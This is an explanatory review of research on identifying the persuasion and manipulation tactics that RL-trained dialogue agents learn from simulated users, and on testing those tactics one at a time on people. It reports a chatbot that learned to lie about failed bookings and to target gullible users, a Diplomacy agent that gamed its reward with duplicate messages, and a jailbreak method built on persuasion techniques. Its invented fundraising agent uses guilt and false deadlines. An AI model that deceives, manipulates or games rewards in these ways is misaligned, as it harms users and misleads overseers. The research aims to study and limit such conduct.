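# Extracting persuasion and manipulation tactics from trained AI agents and testing them one by one on people

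## Why test an agent's tactics separately instead of testing the whole agent?

Some AI agents hold conversations to change what a person believes or does, for instance to raise money for a charity, sell a product or encourage healthier habits. Developers often train these agents on simulated users, which are models that play the part of people, because simulated conversations cost little and an agent that is still learning can't harm anyone in them. An agent that learns to influence a simulated user may have learned how to influence people, or only how to influence the simulator. Researchers can check by testing the whole agent on people. They can also read its conversations, identify its tactics (the recurring ways it influences its listener), and test each tactic on people in a controlled experiment.

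### How an agent learns to influence its users

An agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that chooses its next action or message based on what has happened so far. A reward is a number that scores the result. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the total reward. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) uses the video game Pac-Man as an example, where the game is the world in which the agent acts, the points are the reward, and the policy is roughly "keep away from the ghosts and eat the pellets". In a conversation, the other person takes the place of the game, and the agent chooses each new message in light of the person's answers. If a language model plays the person, the agent can practise on thousands of conversations.

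Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026), in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, built an agent like this to ask for donations to Save the Children. At each turn, its policy uses the conversation so far and an estimate of the donor's personality to pick one of 27 named strategies, such as an appeal to logic or to the charity's credibility. A language model plays the donor. The reward combines three predicted quantities: whether the donor agrees to give (weight 0.4), how much (0.4), and a penalty for backing out (0.2). Zeng and colleagues also judged the finished agent by predicted rewards, with no human donors. The predictors were weak. The donation predictor accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes, and the agreement predictor accounted for under 2%.

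An agent rewarded for what the user does can learn to manipulate without being asked to, because any message that gets the user to act in the desired way earns reward, regardless of why it worked. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe this as an incentive, meaning that a causal path runs from the agent's action, through the person's state of mind, to the reward. They add that an incentive does not guarantee manipulation, because an agent with too little data or training may never learn to use that path.

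In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) rewarded a safety-trained chatbot for approval from simulated users, and it learned to manipulate them. In one setting, when the chatbot's ticket-booking tool failed without the user seeing it, the chatbot learned to report a successful booking or make the user doubt whether the trip was a good idea. When the researchers had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying and discouraged users from taking the trip instead. In a therapy-like setting, they made only 2% of the simulated users gullible. The chatbot learned to recognise those users and encourage their harmful impulses while giving everyone else sensible advice. The researchers ran no experiments with real users, citing the cost and possible ethical problems.

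### Behaviour that works only on the simulator

A simulator artefact is behaviour that earns reward because of a quirk of the simulated user and does not work on people. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained customer-service agents against a simulated customer with a low "temperature" (the setting that controls how much a language model varies its output) and against one with a high temperature. The agent trained with the more predictable, low-temperature customer earned more reward, and earned it faster, but did worse on an outside benchmark. The paper's explanation is that an agent can learn phrasings that coax extra hints out of a predictable simulator. The benchmark also used simulated customers, so the comparison shows overfitting to one simulator but not how either agent would perform with people.

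Simulated users differ considerably from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in a standard test of customer-service agents. The simulators cooperated too readily, gave all their details at once, and quietly changed course when the agent made a mistake, whereas people pushed back. As a result, agents succeeded more often with simulators than with people. On a 0–100 index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while one group of people compared with another scored 92.7.

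*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared how people and language models respond to persuasive arguments and found only slight agreement, with Cohen's kappa between 0.079 and 0.178 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). The models gave less weight to emotional appeals than people do, and more to signals of credibility. An agent trained on simulated donors with this bias would learn to rely on credentials. It might also stop using an emotional appeal that works well on people, and the finished agent's transcripts would not show that the appeal had been lost.

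Simulated users also fall out of character. In a sample conversation from Zeng and colleagues, the simulated donor asks whether $2 would "feel comfortable for you today", which is something the fundraiser would say. The software labels the question as the donor naming an amount.

### What a replay shows

Here is an invented example, much simpler than the agent that Zeng and colleagues built. A charity trains a donation agent on simulated donors. Each donor starts with a small sum and may give away any part of it, and the agent's reward is the amount given. Before training, the agent describes the charity's work and asks politely. After training, its transcripts show three tactics:

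- guilt: the agent tells a hesitant donor that a child will go without a meal because of that donor's choice;
- a matching offer: the agent promises that a sponsor will double whatever the donor gives;
- a false deadline: the agent claims that the appeal closes at midnight, which is untrue.

A genuine matching offer gives donors a reason they can weigh, while the false deadline is manipulation because it works by impairing their reasoning. The simulated donors now give more, and the charity wants to know whether real people would too.

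A replay tests the whole trained agent, unchanged, on human participants. The charity recruits several hundred people, gives each the same sum, and has a computer randomly assign each person a treatment, either the trained agent or the untrained version. The people who talk to the untrained version are the control group, and their donations show what people would have given without the agent's training. Random assignment makes the comparison fair because it spreads generosity, income and mood about evenly over the two groups, provided that the groups are large. If participants picked their own agent, generous people might mostly choose one of them, and the charity would mistake their generosity for the agent's skill.

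The choice of control group determines what an experiment measures. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) compared participants who talked to a model that argued for one side with a control group that read information cards favouring one side. Their comparison therefore measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, which is a stricter test than a comparison with no information.

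The closest published work to a replay of simulator-trained agents concerns help with writing. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one assistant against different simulators. Training against a language model playing a user raised the assistant's score with that same simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. They then had 283 people work on a piece of writing with two versions side by side. People preferred the trained version to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is about chance. They preferred a copy trained against a simulator fitted to real chat logs 58.1% of the time. A replay can therefore show that a large simulated gain doesn't carry over to people, or confirm that a gain does.

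Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024, *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*) did something similar for donations. They trained their agent on human conversations and on versions that a language model had rewritten with better replies. Fifteen people then talked to it and to rival agents, and could give each up to $2. They gave it $0.57 on average, against $0.52 for the next best agent. With a standard deviation of $0.75, the sample was too small to show which of the two did better. Simulated donors had given $0.85 and $0.64. Hong and colleagues suggest that their agent does best with unfriendly donors and that the simulation contained more of them. That may be right, but their test with people could not check it.

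### What a replay leaves open

Suppose the invented charity runs its replay and people give the trained agent no more than the untrained one. The charity couldn't tell whether all three tactics work only in the simulator or whether the matching offer raises donations while the guilt lowers them by the same amount. If people gave the trained agent more, the charity still wouldn't know which tactics had worked. The matching offer might account for the whole increase while the false deadline only deceives people. If the charity knew this, it could drop the lie without losing donations.

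*A virtual pilot optimization trial for African American/Black and Latino persons*, an HIV study, points out that testing a package of components as a whole doesn't show which ones helped or undermined others if the package succeeds, or whether any were promising if it fails. *Optimizing Multicomponent Interventions to Improve Child Mental Health Following Reintegration From Institutions* addresses this by switching each of three components (family support, trauma-focused care and a savings account) on or off independently, so that the researchers can estimate what each contributes.

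The tactics an agent uses most may not be the ones that work, which is a reason to test them experimentally. Akbulut and colleagues found, across 10,101 participants and the topics of public policy, finance and health, that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict its success in changing beliefs or behaviour.

The results of a replay also go out of date quickly. The copies that Suh and colleagues compared had the same starting model, training method and judges, and the verdict changed when only the simulator differed. Simulators also keep changing. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes one that learns from people's own reports of why they sent each message as well as from ordinary chat logs, and an agent trained against it may well pick up different habits. A replay's result is about one agent, while a finding about guilt appeals is more likely to apply to the next agent,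 as long as that agent also uses guilt. It still may not apply, since Akbulut and colleagues found that their results differed between topics and between the US, the UK and India, and results for single tactics may vary just as much.

Testing the whole agent is the right way to find out whether it influences people, because it keeps the agent's timing and adaptation intact. The agent that Hong and colleagues built told a donor who feared waste what share of each dollar reaches children, and it answered a busy parent with an emotional appeal about other people's sick children. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained did harm by choosing whom to target. An experimenter who sends a guilt message to randomly chosen people at a fixed moment measures the effect of guilt without the agent's judgement about when to use it and on whom, and that judgement may be most of the agent's skill.

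Health researchers end up testing both the components and the whole. *Optimizing a Behavioral Sleep Intervention for Gynecologic Cancer Survivors* follows a framework in which researchers first test the components in a randomised experiment, then assemble a final package and test it in a trial. An agent developer could work in the same order. There is also an ethical reason to test tactics separately. A replay exposes participants to everything the agent does, which for the therapy chatbot would include encouragement to take drugs, whereas an experimenter testing single tactics can soften a tactic or leave it out.

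### From transcripts to an experiment

For the invented charity, separate testing would go as follows.

1. **Collect transcripts.** The charity saves conversations with simulated donors from before and after training. It needs both, because a tactic that the agent used all along is not a product of the training.
2. **Code them.** A coder, who may be a person or a language model, assigns tactics to pieces of each transcript. The coder follows a codebook, a written list of tactics with definitions, examples and decision rules.
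3. **Pick the tactics that training made more common.** In the example these are guilt, the matching offer and the false deadline.
4. **Write a treatment for each.** For guilt this could be a single extra sentence in an otherwise identical request for money.
5. **Randomise.** For every participant, the computer draws lots separately for each tactic. People whose request lacks the guilt sentence serve as the control group for guilt, whatever else their request contains.
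6. **Compare with the simulator's prediction.** The charity sends the same requests to simulated donors and sets the effect of each tactic on them beside its effect on people.

The transcripts cannot show whether guilt raises donations, because the trained agent uses it on hesitant donors, who give little. Guilt would therefore appear alongside small donations even if it raised every one of them. In step 5, a computer randomly decides who sees the guilt sentence, so hesitant and willing donors are equally likely to get it.

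No published study has run all six steps. Zeng and colleagues trained an agent with a simulator, and its actions already have names, which would make the coding easier. Akbulut and colleagues ran an experiment on people with a control group and counted cues, but they varied the model's instructions instead of assigning cues one at a time.

In step 6, the charity learns how closely its simulated donors match real people. If the false deadline moves simulated donors but not people, it is probably an artefact of the simulator, unless it works only within a conversation. If it is an artefact, the charity should fix the simulated donor before training another agent on it. If guilt moves people more than it moved the simulated donors, the charity has been underestimating how persuasive its agent is.

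## What counts as a tactic, and which lists of tactics exist?

For labels to be useful in an experiment, a tactic must be something that different coders recognise in an agent's transcripts and that an experimenter can add to or remove from a message without changing the rest. A guilt appeal meets both conditions, but "being persuasive" doesn't, because coders would mark different sentences. Rapport is a borderline case because coders may well recognise it, but it builds up over a whole conversation, so an experimenter would struggle to remove it.

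Researchers have published many lists of tactics, mostly to train software that detects or uses persuasion. Few of them planned to test tactics one at a time, so their lists are not well suited to that.

### The PersuasionForGood list

The published list closest to what the invented charity needs is in *Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019). The researchers recruited 1,285 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and collected 1,017 typed conversations between pairs of them. In each pair, one person, chosen at random, had to persuade the other to give part of the task payment to Save the Children. The persuaders were amateurs, but the researchers gave them tips on different strategies, with example sentences. Afterwards, 54% of the people they tried to persuade gave something.

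The researchers drafted a list of tactics from theories of persuasion and a first reading of ten conversations, and four research assistants refined it as they coded. The assistants labelled 300 of the conversations sentence by sentence, because half of the messages contained more than two sentences that did different things. Seven of the ten tactics are appeals:

- **Logical appeal:** reasons and evidence, for example that a donation will help many young children.
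- **Emotion appeal:** stirring a particular feeling by telling a story or by eliciting empathy, anger or guilt. One example sentence is "This should make you mad and want to help."
- **Credibility appeal:** the charity's credentials and record, such as its high ratings or a link to its financial reports.
- **Foot-in-the-door:** a small request first and a larger one later. An example sentence points out that a dollar a day can feed a child for a month.
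- **Self-modeling:** the persuader sets an example, as in "I will match your donation."
- **Personal story:** someone's own experience of giving or of receiving help. One persuader described replacing birthday gifts with donations.
- **Donation information:** how giving works, for instance that the researchers will deduct the money from the task payment.

The other three are kinds of question that help the persuader tailor later appeals and build rapport with the listener. A source-related inquiry is about the charity ("Have you heard of Save the Children?"). A task-related inquiry is about the listener's opinions and expectations ("What do you think of the charity?"). A personal-related inquiry is about the listener's life ("Do you have kids?").

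Of the 4,313 sentences that the assistants labelled, 1,737 contain none of the ten tactics. Credibility appeals are the most common tactic, with 779 sentences, and personal stories are the least common, with 91.

The sentences without a tactic include greetings, thanks and the request for money itself. Wang and colleagues left out donation proposals because every persuader has to make one, so proposals can't explain why some conversations succeed and others don't. They also worried that such a frequent label would dilute their results. This reasoning works for the bare request, but less well for two of the proposals they group with it, naming a specific amount and asking for more, since a persuader can do without either. An experimenter would include the bare request in every participant's message and vary the suggested amount.

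### Lists from news, chatbots and attacks on language models

SemEval is a series of competitions in which organisers set a language task and teams build software to solve it. In *SemEval-2020 Task 11*, Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2020) set the task of finding propaganda techniques in news articles. They started from older lists of techniques, with seven in a work from 1939, at least 24 in a book from 2000, and 67 in a Wikipedia article. They kept only techniques that occur in journalism and that a reader can judge from the article alone. They therefore excluded card stacking, the one-sided selection of facts, because a coder would have to compare several sources to notice it.

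Six professional annotators marked passages of any length, from a single loaded word to a long exaggeration, and found 8,981 of them in 536 articles. Their list had 18 techniques, which the organisers later reduced to 14. The final list includes loaded language, name calling, flag-waving, appeals to fear or prejudice, and whataboutism (answering a criticism by accusing the critic of hypocrisy). *SemEval-2023 Task 3* (Piskorski and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to 23 techniques and nine languages, and teams had to name every technique in each paragraph. One addition is the "appeal to time", which urges readers to act because the moment has come.

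*How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) has the longest of these lists, with 40 techniques in 13 groups. This team, which is not the Zeng and colleagues who trained the donation agent, took the techniques from social science research rather than from transcripts. They used them to rewrite harmful requests so that a language model would comply. The list is therefore a guide to composing messages, which is what an experimenter needs to write a treatment.

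At Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues coded only manipulative cues. They took eight from a larger map of persuasion mechanisms by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, after consulting outside experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. The eight are:

- appeals to guilt;
- appeals to fear;
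- othering and maligning, which includes scapegoating a group;
- raising doubt about the people and institutions around the listener;
- raising doubt about the listener's own perception;
- false promises;
- pressure to conform;
- false urgency or scarcity.

A language model checked every chatbot reply for each cue, and one reply could carry several.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) presents PUPPET, a taxonomy of 17 tactics in three families. Eight tactics, including guilt, flattery, hope and gaslighting, work on emotions. Four, including scarcity and default options, work on attention and how people process information, and five, including authority and popularity, work on social norms. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) keeps all 17 and renames the families emotional, cognitive and social pressure.

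Shen and colleagues used their list mainly to produce behaviour. At each turn their software drew three tactics at random, one from each family, and a chatbot with a hidden goal could use one of them or none. The tactics appear in those transcripts because the researchers suggested them. An agent that has learned from reward alone could use tactics outside the 17.

| List | Source material | Tactics | Unit coded | Labels per unit |
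|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersuasionForGood | Conversations between people about a donation | 10 | Sentence | One |
| SemEval 2020 | News articles | 14 | Passage of any length | One, but passages can overlap |
| SemEval 2023 | News articles in nine languages | 23 | Paragraph | Several |
| Zeng, Lin and colleagues | Social science research | 40 | None (a guide for writing messages) | None |
| DeepMind cues | Conversations between people and a chatbot about public policy | 8 | Chatbot reply | Several |
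| PUPPET | Conversations in which people ask a chatbot for advice | 17 | Chatbot reply | At most one |

Neither the SemEval 2020 list nor the DeepMind cues include a label for sound arguments. If training mainly taught an agent to give better reasons, a coder using either list would conclude that the agent had learned hardly anything.

### Size, fineness and overlap

Anyone who writes a codebook has to choose how much text each label covers. Small units show where a tactic occurs, which helps whoever later turns it into an experimental treatment. But some tactics take more than one sentence. Wang and colleagues define foot-in-the-door as a small request followed by a larger one, yet their single-sentence examples contain only the small request.

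A different problem with large units is that longer ones are more likely to contain a cue. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, report the share of replies that contain at least one cue. Suppose each sentence independently has a 5% chance of containing a cue. A four-sentence reply then contains at least one about 19% of the time, and a ten-sentence reply about 40% of the time. An agent that learned only to write ten sentences instead of four would appear about twice as manipulative.

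It is harder to decide how finely to divide tactics. Wang and colleagues put guilt, anger, empathy and storytelling under one label, emotion appeal. If stories raise donations and guilt lowers them, emotion appeal could seem to have no effect. A later recoding of the same corpus uses 41 tactics. But coders find it harder to tell many categories apart. Two trained annotators choosing among PUPPET's 17 tactics gave the same label to only 55% of 98 chatbot turns.

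Da San Martino and colleagues merged straw man (refuting a distorted version of an opponent's view) and red herring (bringing in something irrelevant) with whataboutism because each was rare, and software learns poorly from few examples. An experimenter needn't merge them, because a tactic that appears five times in the transcripts can be used in five hundred treatment messages.

Matching tactics across lists by name is also risky. PUPPET includes foot-in-the-door too, but in its version the chatbot makes a small commitment look reasonable by comparing it with a large one, for example by suggesting a free trial because the full programme is a lot. Psychologists usually call a large request followed by a smaller one door-in-the-face. The two lists use one name for nearly opposite sequences, so pooling results under that name would average two different tactics.

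Finally, a sentence can use more than one tactic. "Even five cents can help save children's life" is both a small request and a reason to give. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence can belong to several categories, but to keep their model simple they had it predict only the most salient one. In the SemEval 2020 data, annotators could mark overlapping passages and often did. Merging the overlaps in the test articles reduces 1,790 labelled passages to 1,405. Multiple labels make counts messier but are more useful to an experimenter, who needs to know that the five-cents sentence can't test either tactic alone.

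### Wording, aim or effect

A codebook can define a tactic by the words in the message, by what the speaker is trying to do, or by what happens to the listener.

A definition based on wording is the easiest to apply. *Augmenting Non-Collaborative Dialog Systems with Explicit Semantic and Strategic Dialog History* (Zhou, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2019) labels 15 tactics in bargaining conversations, some of them with simple search patterns. For example, the word "please" marks the tactic "communicate politely". A word search gives the same answer every time, but it also counts "please, spare me the excuses" as polite, and it will miss any new way of being polite that a trained agent has found.

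PersuasionForGood defines most of its tactics by their aim. For example, it defines emotion appeal as eliciting emotions in order to influence someone. This suits human speakers, because a coder can usually guess what they intend. But a trained agent may have no intention behind a given sentence, so the practical solution is to code the purpose the sentence would have if a person had written it.

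Several of the DeepMind definitions come close to defining a tactic by its effect, which is what people care about. An appeal to guilt, for example, is "to make someone feel that they have done something wrong". A coder who took that literally could not apply it without knowing how the listener felt.

Defining a tactic by its effect would also make a later experiment circular. Imagine that the charity's agent tells 200 donors that a child will go without a meal because of their choice, and 60 of them give. Another 200 similar donors get a plain request and 60 of them also give, so the guilt message has no effect. Now suppose the codebook defines a guilt appeal as a message that makes a donor give out of guilt, and the coder therefore labels only the 60 messages that were followed by a donation. The charity would conclude that guilt appeals always work, because the definition excludes the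 140 that failed.

A milder version of this mistake, which is easier to make, is to randomly assign the guilt message but count as treated only the participants who report feeling guilty. People who feel guilty about a hungry child are probably more generous to begin with, so comparing them with the control group isn't fair. It's better to define the tactic by the message's content, so that a coder can label it without seeing the reply, and to record guilty feelings as a separate result.

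When an agent is trained on a simulator, coders can also build the simulator's quirks into the codebook. If they call something a guilt appeal when the simulated donor reacts with guilt, the experiment can no longer expose those quirks.

Defining tactics separately from their effects also lets researchers test whether the tactics change minds, and the results can be surprising. Shen and colleagues measured how far 1,035 people's beliefs shifted during a conversation with a chatbot, then scored the transcripts with detection methods from four earlier studies of persuasion and manipulation. Of the nine scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness was reliably related to the size of the shift, and the correlation was weak (0.14).

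### Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

El-Sayed and colleagues use "persuasion" to cover both rational persuasion and manipulation. An output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to convince people with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to convince them by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. Deception, which instils a false belief, is a special case of manipulation.

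Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. An influential account by Susser and colleagues defines it as the covert exploitation of a person's weaknesses in decision-making, but Klenk gives counterexamples in which the influence isn't covert. Blumenthal-Barby distinguishes influence that bypasses reason, outside the person's awareness, from influence that counters reason by triggering an emotion the person is fully aware of. PUPPET uses three criteria (hiddenness, exploitation of vulnerabilities, and targeting at the individual), not all of which have to be met. Smith and colleagues define AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that is hidden from the user.

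Sources classify the guilt appeal differently. PersuasionForGood lists it as one kind of emotion appeal, without classifying it as acceptable or manipulative. Akbulut and colleagues always count it as a manipulative cue, even when every word is true. On Susser's account, an open guilt trip is hardly manipulation, since the donor can see what is going on, but it fits Blumenthal-Barby's reason-countering kind of manipulation well. For Smith and colleagues, the answer depends on whether the agent has a goal that the donor doesn't know about, and a fundraiser who states the goal at the start has no such hidden goal. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition is open to argument here, because they accept that emotion can properly inform a rational decision, and a donor who feels bad on learning that a child is hungry may simply have understood the situation.

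Whether urgency counts as manipulation depends on whether the deadline is real, but real and false deadlines can look identical in a transcript. DeepMind's cue is called "false urgency or scarcity", yet its definition describes pressure through a limited timeframe and doesn't mention whether the timeframe is real. Under the SemEval 2020 rule that a coder must be able to judge from the text alone, false deadlines couldn't be a separate category. A developer can judge them better than a newspaper reader can, because the developer knows what the agent was told and can check whether the appeal really closes at midnight.

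El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and also shames the client's body. Smith and colleagues offer some evidence that secrecy matters. In their experiment, 488 people asked a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal for advice. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards that goal when the interface named the chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives. But the interface also explained how each tactic might influence the user, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the reduction came from removing the secrecy.

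The simplest approach for an experimenter is to label tactics without deciding whether they are manipulative. Coders can record "deadline" or "guilt" as the tactic, and note separately whether the claim is true and whether the listener knows the agent's goal. People who disagree about what counts as manipulation can then use the same data.

### One reply under two schemes

Suppose a donor tells the invented charity's agent that money is tight this month, and the agent answers in six sentences. The table gives a plausible coding under PersuasionForGood, which labels each sentence separately, and shows which sentence would trigger each DeepMind cue.

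| Sentence in the agent's reply | PersuasionForGood | DeepMind cues |
|---|---|---|
| I understand, it's a hard time for many of us. | No tactic | None |
| If you keep the whole sum, a child will miss supper tonight. | Emotion appeal | Appeal to guilt |
| Nearly everyone I talked to today gave something. | Personal story, at a stretch | Pressure to conform |
| A sponsor will double whatever you give. | Donation information | None, or false promise if there is no sponsor |
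| The appeal closes at midnight. | Donation information | False urgency |
| Could you give one dollar? | No tactic | None |

A coder using the PersuasionForGood list labels four of the six sentences, and gives the matching offer and the deadline the same label as instructions on how to pay. If training made deadlines more common, the charity would see only a rise in "donation information" and might conclude that its agent had become more helpful. A coder using the DeepMind cues labels the deadline and distinguishes guilt from other emotions, but has no label for a genuine matching offer, which may be the most effective of the six sentences. That coder also counts the reply once as containing manipulation, however many cues are in it.

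Neither list has a separate label for each of the three tactics the charity wants to test. Even if the charity combined the two lists, it would have to write its own definition of the matching offer.

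## How are tactics discovered when no existing list fits the transcripts?

The published lists describe how people persuade other people. A trained agent will use many of the same tactics, because it usually starts as a language model that has learned from human writing. But it earns reward for any message that works on the simulated user, even one a human fundraiser wouldn't write. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate over territory, and gave it a small reward for each message it sent. The agent learned to send duplicate messages. A coder working from a list of human tactics might label these as repetition for emphasis and miss that they earned reward.

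Even when an agent chooses from a fixed list of tactics, its transcripts may contain tactics that were never on the list. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave language models eleven named strategies, including flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority. The models used them to argue for false claims, for instance that the poet Eugen Roth worked in Paris when he had worked in Munich, and the listeners were also language models. Ju and colleagues then trained three of the persuaders on pairs of messages, one that had convinced the listener and one that had failed. Each message was labelled with a strategy, but the training favoured the whole successful message, including its length, tone and any invented evidence.

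A large "other" category, made up of sentences that coders can't match to any tactic, is one sign that a list doesn't fit. In the PersuasionForGood data it holds 40% of the sentences, most of them probably harmless. In a trained agent's transcripts, a category that large could include a tactic that nobody has named. The invented charity can compare the category's share before and after training. If the share grew, the agent learned to write something that the list doesn't cover, which may or may not be a tactic. A small share doesn't prove that the list fits, because coders can put a new tactic under an existing label, for example by coding the false deadline as donation information.

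Suppose the charity's agent has also learned to say "Thank you for feeding a child today" to people who haven't agreed to donate. A coder using the PersuasionForGood list would treat this as ordinary thanks and record no tactic.

### Reading the transcripts without a list

Inductive coding means building the codebook from the transcripts. Coders read a sample without a list of tactics and write a short note beside each passage describing what it does. For the early thank-you, one coder might write "thanks the donor too soon" and another "talks as if the donor had already decided".

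Next the coders group the notes. Those two clearly belong together, but the coders also have to decide whether "Which child would you like to help?" belongs with them, since it likewise treats the gift as settled. Then they write a definition, such as "the agent speaks of the gift as made before the donor has agreed to give". They add an example, a near miss (thanking the donor after they say yes) and a rule for doubtful cases, such as a donor who says "maybe".

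Finally, people who took no part in writing the definition apply it to transcripts that nobody has read yet. If they disagree about which passages qualify, the definition needs to be revised. If the tactic hardly appears in the new transcripts, it was probably a peculiarity of the first sample.

Wang and colleagues drafted their list partly by reading ten conversations, a sample small enough to miss uncommon tactics. A tactic that occurs in one conversation out of twenty has a 60% chance of not appearing in a sample of ten, and coders would need to read about 59 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

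Researchers can find tactics by reading texts and then test them on people. *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (Fong and Grimmer, 2023) tested whether reminding Americans of their country's commitments to Hong Kong would raise support for the protesters there. Fong and Grimmer read speeches in Congress and found six other arguments that speakers used alongside this reminder, including the protesters' bravery and China's mistreatment of its own citizens. They wrote many versions of all seven arguments, combined them at random into short texts, and gave each participant one text. They ran the experiment twice, with about 2,000 people each time. The reminder raised support by 5.2 points out of 100 in the first run and 2.7 in the second. The other six arguments had no detectable effect in either run.

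In inductive coding, readers tend to notice tactics they already have a word for. The method is also too slow for large sets of transcripts. The Diplomacy agent's training produced 6,400 transcripts of roughly 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) each, more than any team of coders could read.

### Asking a language model to name the tactics

A language model can name the tactics much faster. In *Zero-shot Persuasive Chatbots with LLM-Generated Strategies and Information Retrieval*, Furumai, Legaspi and colleagues (2024) built PersuaBot, a chatbot that names the tactics in each reply before sending it. They wanted to remove falsehoods without making the chatbot less persuasive.

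PersuaBot first has a language model draft a reply. It then prompts the model to split the draft into sections and state the strategy behind each one in its own words, without a list. The software checks every factual claim against the charity's website and replaces unsupported ones in the final reply, while keeping the strategy. In one example, the draft described a girl called Maria who returned to school with Save the Children's help. The website didn't mention her, but the strategy was "tell an impact story", so the software searched for a true story and found one about two sisters injured by a landmine in Yemen.

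Simulated conversations about donating produced 1,714 strategy labels, which Furumai and colleagues sorted with a language model's help into 72 different strategies in nine groups. Two other tasks, recommending travel to Japan and giving health advice, yielded 82 and 51 strategies.

Furumai and colleagues also had 160 people each play a possible donor, talk to one of four chatbots and rate it. PersuaBot scored 3.9 out of 5 for persuasiveness, the plain language model 3.5, and a chatbot with handwritten strategies 3.3. They credit the variety of strategies for part of PersuaBot's persuasiveness. But the experiment didn't test any strategy on its own, and PersuaBot takes its strategies from the plain model's drafts, so those two chatbots used much the same tactics and differed mainly in their facts.

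The method needs only the trained agent's transcripts, and it labels every section of every reply. Because every section gets a strategy, there is no "other" category to show when something doesn't fit. The labels also tend to be flattering or vague. One of the nine groups, "donations and their impact", is a topic rather than a strategy. A language model would probably label the charity's early thank-you "express gratitude", which would hide the tactic in a harmless category. The labels are most useful as a first draft for people to check against the passages.

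### Finding features that predict a response

Reading and labelling show what an agent does, but not which parts of it go with a larger donation. Fong and Grimmer proposed a statistical method for this in *Discovery of Treatments from Text Corpora* (2016). It takes in texts together with people's responses to them, and looks for hidden features that account for both. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) sets out the model. Each text i has a row of zeros and ones, Zᵢ, with a 1 for every feature that the text contains. Two equations link that row to the data:

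- words: Xᵢ ~ Normal(ZᵢA, σ²)
- response: Yᵢ ~ Normal(Zᵢβ, 1/τ)

Xᵢ records how often each word occurs in the text, and A records which words go with which feature. Yᵢ is the response, such as a donation. β gives the amount by which each feature raises or lowers the response. σ² and 1/τ are the variation that the features don't explain. If a request contains two features whose β values are +$0.20 and −$0.05, the model predicts a donation $0.15 higher than for a request with no features.

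The software estimates Z, A and β together, so it favours groups of words that are also associated with the response. For each feature, it returns typical words and an estimate of β. The researcher has to name each feature.

Features can be hard to name, as Fong and Grimmer found when they applied the method to Donald Trump's tweets from 2017. The polling firm YouGov had asked Democrats, Republicans and independents to rate the tweets, with ratings from −200 to 200. One feature was easy to name. Its words included "fake", "news", "media" and "cnn", and it marked attacks on the press and Hillary Clinton. It lowered ratings by 45 points among Democrats and by 19 even among Republicans. An experimenter couldn't write a treatment for two other features, because one mixed boasts about the economy with support for a Senate candidate in Alabama, and the other mixed North Korea with the stock market.

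Even the clear feature partly reflected tone. Tweets that attacked the press were also more negative, and when Fong and Grimmer accounted for this, the drop among Democrats shrank from 45 points to 34.

The features are mostly topics, as expected from a method based on word counts. On the charity's transcripts, the method would probably separate requests about schools from requests about food before it found appeals to guilt. It would miss the early thank-you, because that tactic uses the same words as ordinary thanks and differs only in timing.

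### Why discovery and estimation need separate data

A researcher who looks for features that correlate with larger donations will find some by chance. If the charity tests 100 features that have no effect, about five will pass the usual 5% significance test. All five will seem to work if it estimates their effects on the same conversations, because it chose them for their apparent effects there. If it tests them on conversations it has set aside, each has only a 5% chance of passing again, and most likely none will.

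Using the same data to discover features and to measure their effects also leaves it unclear what the researcher is estimating, because the discovered features depend on the responses. If the computer had happened to assign the texts to different people, the responses would have been different and the software would have found other features, so there is no fixed tactic whose effect the study could measure.

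Fong and Grimmer therefore split the data. They used two-thirds of the tweets to discover the features and fix a rule, which they call a codebook function, for deciding from a text alone whether it contains a feature. They applied the rule to the remaining third without looking at the ratings, and only then estimated the effects. They kept all three groups' ratings of a tweet in the same part, since otherwise the test data would have contained tweets already used for discovery. The charity should likewise keep all conversations with the same simulated donor in the same part, because one donor is likely to react in similar ways each time.

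Splitting the data leaves less for each step. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) avoids this by learning its features from an outside collection of texts, which leaves all of the researcher's own data for testing.

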